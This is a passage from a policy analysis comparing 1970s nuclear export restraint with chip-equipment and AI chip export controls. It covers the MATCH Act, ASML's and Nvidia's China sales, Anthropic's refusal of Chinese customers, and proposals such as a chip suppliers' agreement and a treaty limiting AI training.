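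The bureau exempted companies in listed friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from most of the new requirements. It also exempted equipment from other countries with equivalent controls. The rule is therefore partly a threat, since Washington could withdraw an ally's exemption if its controls were too weak.

The United States could now cut ASML or Tokyo Electron off from American technology, fine them or seize their assets. In the 1970s it had little comparable leverage over France or West Germany.

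It may not be willing to do this to an ally's company. ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration gave way within months. ChinaTalk argues that allies have less reason to resist this time, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while the equipment controls threaten only particular companies. That may underestimate how much ASML matters to the Netherlands.

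### Servicing, and a deadline for the allies

The three governments still differ most over machines already in China. The United States forbids its companies to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still allow it. They also let China buy hundreds of older DUV machines that it could use for multi-patterning, according to FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that wants stricter controls. The Trump administration has not substantially changed the equipment rules since December 2024, so members of Congress have tried to act instead.

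Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House in April 2026, and it passed the Foreign Affairs Committee that month (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). It would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*). It would also end sales, servicing and technical support to all facilities run by five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Allies would have 150 days to align their controls. The Commerce Department would then have to use the foreign direct product rule against any that had not, although a national security waiver could allow more time for talks (CNAS, 2026).

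It is uncertain how much damage ending servicing would do. FDD Action thinks it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years, and ChinaTalk cites experts who expect China's most advanced machines to stop working within a year. But ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could go to work directly for the factories. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. For example, a DUV machine regularly needs a new laser light source, which usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply a substitute.

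Withdrawing the engineers would also remove one of the few ways to see how the machines are being used. When someone warned that Chinese factories might resell production lines to military manufacturers, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that exporters usually had staff on site. Those employees are a poor substitute for IAEA inspectors, since they work for the seller and visit at the customer's invitation, but no international agency inspects chip factories.

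The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least June 2026, arguing that it must decide its own export controls. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of a Politico report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner. Chancellor Schmidt said much the same to the Americans in 1977 about West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil.

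By early December Congress had tied the bill to its annual defence bill, but it might still be delayed until 2027. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said it was too broad and needed changes first, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), a report on the Dutch technology news site IO+. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to try to stop the bill.

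The 1978 nuclear export law shows how such deadlines can fail. Euratom missed the one Congress had set and still recovered its fuel supplies by offering to "discuss" new terms. The MATCH Act's supporters seem to have anticipated such delays. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control*, officials would have to certify either that allies had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed. But if certifying failure meant a serious quarrel with Europe, an administration would have good reason to call any partial concession a success.

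### What the sellers have lost

ASML's sales to China did not collapse when the controls began. Chinese companies bought about $13 billion worth of DUV machines in 2024 and 2025, and HardverFokusz.hu cites an estimate that they have stockpiled more than 300. China's share of ASML's business then fell:

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 49% of machine sales |
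| 2024 | 41% of machine sales |
| 2025 | 33% |
| 2026, forecast | About 20% of all sales |

The last figure comes from the company's October results, as reported by Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It includes servicing, which the 2024 figures leave out, so they are not quite comparable.

The fall in China's share also overstates what the controls have cost ASML. China probably bought some machines in 2024 that it would otherwise have ordered later, much as nuclear customers rushed in before the American fuel deadline of June 1974. China's share can also fall while sales there hold steady, if ASML's sales elsewhere grow, and the AI boom has kept demand for its best machines high. In July 2026 ASML raised its forecast for total sales and kept China's expected share at about 20 per cent, so it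 expected more money from China than before (Eastmoney's *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* (2026)).

The MATCH Act could cost more than the existing controls. Its ban on sales and servicing puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If that is a yearly figure, it is somewhat less than 1 per cent of Dutch national output. West Germany's contract with Brazil was worth less than 0.1 per cent of German output a year. Both figures are gross sales, not profits. ASML would also pay less to German suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, so part of the loss would fall on Germany.

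Japanese companies depended on China more than some of their rivals did at the start of this period. China accounted for 33 per cent of their overseas equipment sales in the 2021 financial year, according to the journalist who questioned the trade minister. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, cited Japanese reports that the 2023 rules would affect about ten companies, and expected them to suffer more than American and Dutch ones. American companies face the strictest rules, because they can't service machines that their Japanese competitors may still repair.

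### How the two cases line up

| | Nuclear plants in the 1970s | Chip-making equipment since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Several possible sellers of reprocessing plants | One seller of EUV machines, a few of most others |
| Buyers | Several, mostly small customers | Mainly China, one of the largest customers |
| Who bore the cost | French and West German exporters; the owners of the Barnwell plant | ASML, and Japanese and American equipment makers |
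| American leverage | Loans, fuel, aid and arms, mostly used on buyers | Control of technology that other sellers need |
| Signed contracts | Suppliers usually honoured them | New licence rules also apply to unfilled orders |
| Coordination | A suppliers' group with written guidelines | Separate national rules, after talks among three governments |
| Buyers' alternatives | Centrifuges in Pakistan and Brazil | Chinese machines for most steps, but not advanced lithography |

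The chip-equipment controls have protected existing contracts much less than the French and West German moratoria did, because they apply according to when the equipment ships. An American company with an unfilled Chinese order needed a licence from the day the first rule appeared. The Dutch government gave ASML and its customers almost six months' warning in 2023 but only a day in 2024. Shorter notice is harder on the seller but gives the buyer less time to stockpile.

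The American chip-equipment rules are more lenient than the 1978 Act about equipment that has already arrived. In 2024 the Commerce Department explained that a Chinese company could still move a machine from a warehouse to the factory it was bought for. Under the 1978 Act, the United States tried to place new conditions on nuclear exports it had made years earlier.

Many of the companies and other parties that commented on the 2022 rule complained that it was unilateral and that foreign equipment outside American control could undercut it. They also predicted that foreign companies would "design out" American parts so that American law no longer applied to their products. Some customers had similarly turned away from American reactor fuel in the 1970s. By December 2024 the Commerce Department had found that blacklisted Chinese companies were still buying equipment made outside the United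 States.

ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so one government can withhold them from Chinese chipmakers without being undercut and without the agreement that nuclear suppliers needed. Cooperation matters much more for etching and deposition machines. CNAS, an American think tank, argues that even allies who share the long-term worry do not want to be first to leave such a large market. Canada faced the same problem in Argentina.

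The three governments have not created an equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2023 the Commerce Department still described its controls as anticipating their adoption by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block adoption. Moscow had its own reasons to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it has no comparable interest in keeping advanced chips from China. A small coalition can act faster, but its members can more easily interpret shared commitments differently.

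### Can China build its own machines?

China has made uneven progress. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may be slower, and that China could not quickly make enough of them to replace its Japanese machines. China is much further behind in lithography. ChinaTalk thinks that if ASML's machines stopped working, China's production of advanced chips might not recover for some years.

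This suggests that the controls on lithography probably delay China most. Withholding an etching machine that a Chinese company can also make costs the seller money and gives its Chinese competitor a customer. An amendment to a House bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would address this by having officials check whether rival countries already make comparable machines in large numbers. It also lists components that might be harder to replace, such as deep ultraviolet light sources and specialised optics.

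Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology. ASML would lose sales under the act, so he has a reason to say this, but the argument is plausible. A Chinese factory that can buy an ASML machine has little reason to risk production on an unproven domestic one. If it can't buy one, it has to help the domestic manufacturer improve.

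The Commerce Department wrote in 2024 that Chinese leaders had been seeking an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry for decades, and found that China had responded to the controls by paying for more research, new factories and domestic equipment makers. The controls therefore seem to have sped up an existing policy, as the refusal to supply centrifuges may have done in Brazil.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, accepts that restricting the most advanced machines is necessary to protect know-how. He argues that controlled sales of other machines make it easier to assess and steer what China is developing. American officials once made a similar case for remaining the dominant supplier of reactor fuel, although the dispute with India over fuel for Tarapur showed the limits of that influence. China depends more on ASML than India did on American fuel, but it also has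 far more money to spend on ending that dependence.

### Nonproliferation or economic rivalry?

The main argument for treating the controls as a successor to nuclear restraint is that chip equipment, like enrichment technology, can serve both civilian and military customers, and a seller can't easily tell which it is helping. The American rules refer repeatedly to nuclear weapons design, missiles and surveillance. Dutch ministers cited security in both 2023 and 2024, and said their country's leading position brought responsibilities. All three governments are also restricting their own profitable companies.

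But governments have also been open about wanting to protect a lead. In 2024 the Commerce Department complained that China's plans would damage the "technology leadership of the United States and its allies". Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulations, lists maintaining Dutch technological leadership among the aims of the 2023 order. One sponsor of the MATCH Act speaks of jobs and "fairness for American companies" in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Congressman Baumgartner. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) includes a finding that Chinese equipment makers should not benefit from American or allied technology or components. A rule against supplying a rival's toolmakers is hard to distinguish from economic competition, although it would also help to enforce the other controls.

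Under the controls, however, Western equipment makers lose Chinese sales now and may face stronger Chinese competitors later. If the controls protect an industry, it is more likely to be chip design or AI, where Western companies benefit when Chinese rivals have worse chips. For the governments, this commercial advantage is hard to separate from the military one, because the same chips provide both.

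The nuclear guidelines covered sales to every country without nuclear weapons, and a buyer could obtain most equipment by accepting inspections. The chip-equipment controls are meant to limit the military forces of an existing rival, not to prevent a new nuclear state. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and the Netherlands would not currently sell it an EUV machine under any form of inspection.

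In this respect the controls are more like CoCom, the Western allies' committee on trade with Communist countries. But CoCom's members could veto one another's exports, whereas the Netherlands cannot veto American companies' sales to China, including sales of AI chips.

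## What do the cases imply for governments asked to forgo AI revenue?

The nuclear cases show only that the money in a technology does not by itself make restraint impossible. Governments gave up legal exports with willing buyers, at least partly for security. But they gave up only a small part of the nuclear trade, whereas the AI products that worry governments most also earn the most. The main seller of AI is the United States, which in the 1970s was the country pressuring other nuclear suppliers.

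### The argument

The argument from nuclear exports to AI has four steps:

1. In the 1970s France, West Germany, Canada and the United States gave up nuclear business that might have helped other countries make bombs.
2. The business was legal, and rival suppliers might have taken it.
3. Advanced AI may also create serious dangers, for example by strengthening a hostile army or making cyberattacks and biological weapons easier.
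4. Governments could therefore forgo some AI revenue for security, even if their companies object.

Supplier states did forgo nuclear exports for nonproliferation, but in most of the cases their security and commercial interests favored the same decision, or they lost little money. France's cancellation of its deal with Pakistan is the clearest exception. It shows that a government can put security ahead of exports, but it is weak evidence of what governments would do if much more money were at stake.

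The nuclear suppliers also had few buyers to refuse. Asterisk magazine argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons mainly because most governments decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Almost every government and large company wants advanced AI, so AI suppliers would have many more buyers to refuse.

Researchers have often compared AI with nuclear technology, but they have seldom looked at the export deals that suppliers gave up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them under four headings: the early years of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Forgone export deals do not have their own heading. Hatz defends the comparison against critics who find the two technologies too different, arguing that it is also useful to know which nuclear policies would fail for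 AI.

### Is there a small part to give up?

A nuclear supplier could refuse to sell a reprocessing plant and still sell the reactor. In the nearest AI equivalent, governments could control the advanced chips in data centres and leave the rest of the chip trade alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both need an input that is hard to make, which for AI is these chips. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that they make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

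He also finds the sellers in the AI chip supply chain easier to organise than nuclear suppliers, because there are fewer of them. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

But Belfield counts chips rather than revenue, which is what matters to a supplier. Reprocessing plants brought in little compared with reactors, whereas the best AI chips are the most valuable goods their makers sell. A government can still limit the loss by refusing sales only to certain countries, but it then gives up a customer rather than a minor product.

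Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, doubt that AI has a separable part at all. They write that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, because a country can run reactors without reprocessing or enriching to bomb grade. An AI system that helps scientists design drugs, however, could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should focus on how states use AI, although they accept that chip controls can limit who builds the most advanced models.

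The point about AI is sound, but the claim that reprocessing has "no peaceful purpose" makes the nuclear line sharper than it was. The American government had planned to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, and France built a profitable business on reprocessing. Suppliers drew the line between reactors and sensitive plants after India's test, over the objections of buyers who wanted the plants for fuel. Governments could draw a similar line in AI without a clean technical boundary, but they would have a harder time defending it because many more customers would have a legitimate complaint.

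AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison more completely. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. It argues that plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition but chips do not. Smugglers already move chips and China may learn to make its own, so on this view export controls would only delay the spread of AI.

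Nuclear controls often only bought time too. Pakistan and Brazil both learned to enrich uranium after suppliers refused them what they wanted. The stronger objection is that AI controls may buy less time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, models what happens after one developer demonstrates a new AI capability. In the model, better hardware, better algorithms and spreading knowledge reduce the cost of reproducing it, so more and more actors find it worth acquiring. A supplier that gives up a sale may therefore get a few years of delay, or less, whereas withholding the French plant held back Pakistan's plutonium for decades.

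AI Frontiers points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful as it improves. A chip supplier can therefore reduce the danger by selling older models, which a nuclear supplier could not do because an old reprocessing plant separates plutonium as well as a new one. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes American policy as letting China buy chips that a newer generation has already surpassed and using the revenue to develop the next one. Partial restraint thus costs chip suppliers less revenue than it cost nuclear suppliers, but it is also easier to erode, since each new chip makes the previous one look safe to sell. Elcano puts the American lead over China at between six and 18 months, compared with an earlier goal of four to five years.

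### Chip sales to China

The US government has repeatedly changed its rules on which AI chips American companies may sell to China. It first restricted these sales in October 2022, in the same rule that covered chip-making equipment. Its decisions in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern two chips from Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer: the H20, a weaker chip made to comply with earlier rules, and the more powerful H200.

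| Date | Who acted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | United States | Required licences for the H20, which stopped sales |
| July 2025 | United States | Agreed to license the H20 again |
| Late 2025 | United States | President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved customers |
| January 2026 | United States | Began to review H200 applications one by one |
| August 2026 | China | Admitted H200s under its own import licences |
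| 16 November 2026 | United States | Restricted remote use of advanced chips in other countries |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia | Announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips |

Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments because of the H20 decision, according to its results for the quarter. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of the chips, which it had designed to satisfy the government's rules. No nuclear supplier in the 1970s is known to have lost as much on a cancelled deal, even allowing for inflation, yet Washington reversed the H20 decision within about three months.

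The H200 arrangement gave the American government an additional, financial reason to permit the sales. The chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, had to enter the United States on their way to China, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff on them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full price, it would have raised about $600 million.

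China then kept most of the chips out. The United States approved ten Chinese customers, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). China began to admit some chips in August. Each buyer had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

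Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, who thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than depend on Nvidia's better ones. By contrast, the nuclear buyers South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil all wanted the plants, so a supplier that refused gave up a real order. When Nvidia stopped shipping H200s, it was partly giving up sales that Beijing was already blocking. Nvidia did not explain the decision, so the halt is poor evidence that a company will sacrifice revenue for security. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), however, quotes its new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

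The rule of 16 November is a better example of a government accepting a loss. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use chips they could not import. The rule requires data centres abroad that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters also need extra licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk of diversion.

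Control of the policy had been shifting inside the American government, much as it did in France in 1976. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The bureau issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited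 to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, diplomatic concerns delayed the restriction at least as much as commercial ones did.

### How large is the sacrifice?

The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027, Technopolis News reports. That is 0.15 to 0.2 per cent of American output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year. West Germany refused to give up its contract with Brazil, the largest nuclear deal in dispute, though it was worth less than 0.1 per cent of West German output a year.

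By this measure Washington has accepted a larger loss than Bonn would. But the forecast includes only the sales Nvidia would lose, not those it could make elsewhere. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said total revenue would not suffer because customers were already waiting for its newer chips. Kraftwerk Union, the German reactor builder, had no such queue. Refusing one customer loses little revenue while AI chips are scarce, but that would change if supply caught up with demand.

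Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". China's import limits weaken his case, because they suggest that the Chinese government wants to support Chinese chipmakers whether or not the US government lets Nvidia sell there.

### Companies that turned customers away

In the nuclear cases, companies wanted to sell and governments stopped them. In AI, some companies have stopped sales themselves. In September 2025 the American company Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, stopped serving majority Chinese-owned businesses, including subsidiaries in other countries. An executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The company feared that Beijing would use its models for military and intelligence work.

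According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the executive also accepted that some of these customers would go to competitors. Canada was in the same position when Argentina bought its reactor from West Germany. A refusal by one company denies the buyer very little if other companies offer models that are nearly as good, and China has several of its own. Refusing may still make misuse harder, or at least keep the company from taking part in it.

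Anthropic's motives are also mixed. It gave up real revenue, but doing so served its policy aims. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for technology sanctions on China, and Chinese developers compete with his company. In February 2026 he put the forgone revenue at several hundred million dollars and described the purpose as defending America's technological lead, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Cuts Off CCP-Linked Firms From Claude AI*.

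The same statement said that Anthropic had also refused when the US Department of War pressed it to remove some of its safeguards, including one against mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic Blocks Chinese Communist Party Firms from AI Access, Forfeits Revenue* (2026) reports both decisions. The nuclear cases offer no guide to a company refusing its own government as a customer, because in those cases governments always decided what was too dangerous to sell.

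### Restraint at home

France and West Germany kept reprocessing spent fuel after they stopped selling reprocessing plants. Export controls on AI chips likewise leave American companies free to build the systems that Washington does not want China to have. People who fear the technology itself, whoever owns it, are asking for restraint at home as well. The only nuclear case that resembles this is the American decision to defer domestic commercial reprocessing.

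The fullest proposal of this kind is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They believe that AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks could cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that set limits on training, measured by the total number of calculations a developer uses to produce a model:

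- Developers could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 top chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000.

The treaty would forbid training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, because training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Companies could still sell access to existing models. Scher and colleagues cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group and CoCom as precedents for the treaty's chip embargo. They admit that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist.

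President Carter's deferral of commercial reprocessing is a closer precedent for forgoing AI revenue than any cancelled export, because it restricted what a country's own industry could develop. But it is not an encouraging precedent, because American reprocessing was already failing and Carter could end the Barnwell plant's prospects by refusing to fund it. AI companies raise enormous sums from private investors, so a government would have to forbid them to proceed.

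The sums in AI are also much larger. Barnwell cost $270 million, about 0.013 per cent of American output in 1977. Belfield writes that if current trends continued, the largest training run possible by 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Even $300 billion would be 1 per cent of a year's American output, and that figure covers only the cost of one project, without the income a whole industry would lose.

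Carter hoped other countries would follow, but they mostly did not. That mattered little to American security, because a French or British reprocessing plant did not threaten the United States. Halting AI development would be riskier for the country that went first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They therefore conclude that a halt has to include China from the start.

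The deferral does offer one argument for restraint at home. Ford's advisers had wanted to answer the complaint that Washington was denying other countries plants it meant to build itself. A country that withholds AI chips from others while racing to use them invites the same complaint. Hatz describes an earlier example, the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

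### A suppliers' group for chips

Several authors want to turn the present export controls into something more like the nuclear rules. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Members would export large quantities of top AI chips only to countries that met international safety standards and let an agency check. He would build it in four stages:

1. Chipmakers and the largest buyers report who owns each top chip. Six companies' reports would be enough to start.
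2. Each owner becomes responsible for what happens to its chips, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add features that confirm a chip's location or limit how many can work together.
4. Members stop selling to countries that stay outside the agreement.

The agreement would appeal to sellers mainly because, as under the nuclear guidelines, they could sell to countries that accepted inspection instead of refusing them. Belfield adds that chips go out of date quickly, so buyers could not stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide countries by whether they are allowed the technology, and probably anger China.

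O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, combines the same kind of restriction with regulation of AI developers at home and a promise to share the benefits, an idea he takes from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests common control lists and classes of buyers, and treats the NPT and the treaty banning chemical weapons as the two best models for binding rules.

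None of these schemes could yet work like nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare it with a plant's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls assume governments can check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it goes through a third country and stop people from renting equivalent computing power. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. The November 2026 rule addresses rentals by requiring data centres to identify their customers, which depends on honest reporting.

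Pax Silica, the existing American-led group, resembles a trade alliance more than the London Club. It brings together countries that supply the chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its declaration reflects the idea that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to a speaker quoted in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

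### India's test, and what might replace it

Klyman and Piliero note that nuclear rules were a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Hatz finds many authors making the similar point that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. This could mean that governments will not show restraint until AI causes a catastrophe, which would be a bleak conclusion.

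The suppliers' change of policy in the 1970s suggests that governments may not need a deadly disaster before they give up export revenue. India's nuclear test killed nobody, but it worried exporters because a buyer had made an explosive with equipment they had supplied for civilian use. The closest equivalent for AI would be clear proof that a government had used imported chips to build a dangerous weapon or carry out a serious attack. Weaker evidence has had less effect. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export. The US government responded by closing the remote-access loophole, but it had spent much of the same year approving sales of H200 chips.

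Even a dramatic event might not be enough to make governments forgo AI revenue. France signed both its reprocessing contracts after India's nuclear test and took two or three years to change course. AI could advance a great deal in that time.

### Paying the sellers, and selling something safer

Direct compensation played almost no part in the nuclear cases. Other business, especially France's reprocessing service at La Hague, did more to make restraint acceptable.

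Selling access to computing power while keeping the chips is an imperfect equivalent, because a customer who rents enough chips can train a model and take it home. This is as if La Hague had handed over the plutonium without checking its intended use. Selling answers from a finished model is safer, because the developer keeps the model and can refuse some requests. This is already the main business of several AI companies, so they could earn money from foreign customers while withholding the technology itself. Their control is limited, however, because customers can turn to freely downloadable models instead.

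### Who has leverage over whom?

The United States could press South Korea in 1975 because it was offering a reactor loan. It has similar power now over countries that want American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule dividing countries into three groups with different access to chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the new Trump administration's plan to replace the rule and use chips as leverage in deals with individual countries. In March 2026 officials drafted a rule that would require American permission for nearly every export of AI chips to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

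This leverage works best on countries in the middle. In November 2026 Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over servers that might have been sent on from Malaysia to another country. Malaysia, which wants investment in data centres, said it was also investigating and would not let others use its territory to evade export controls. But using this leverage too often could push buyers towards other suppliers, as the 1974 fuel shortage did with Brazil. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries in the second of Biden's three groups might gradually move away from American technology, partly by adopting open models.

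In the 1970s, the United States could reward or punish the governments it asked to give up nuclear sales. Nobody has comparable leverage over the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for AI. The United States has no more powerful ally to press it, and China limits its own purchases of American chips, so a threat to withhold them carries less weight. If Washington is now the government that must forgo revenue, pressure has to come from its own voters and officials, or from a bargain with Beijing.

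Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the superpowers agreed on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They doubt the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also plan to compare how they test advanced models. The summit still ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By mid-November the two sides had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes,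 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The American and Chinese statements of September covered warnings and exchanges of views, and did not limit what either country could build or sell. These commitments are voluntary and cost neither country any revenue. The first meetings of the nuclear suppliers did not require anyone to cancel a sale either, but they were at least about exports.
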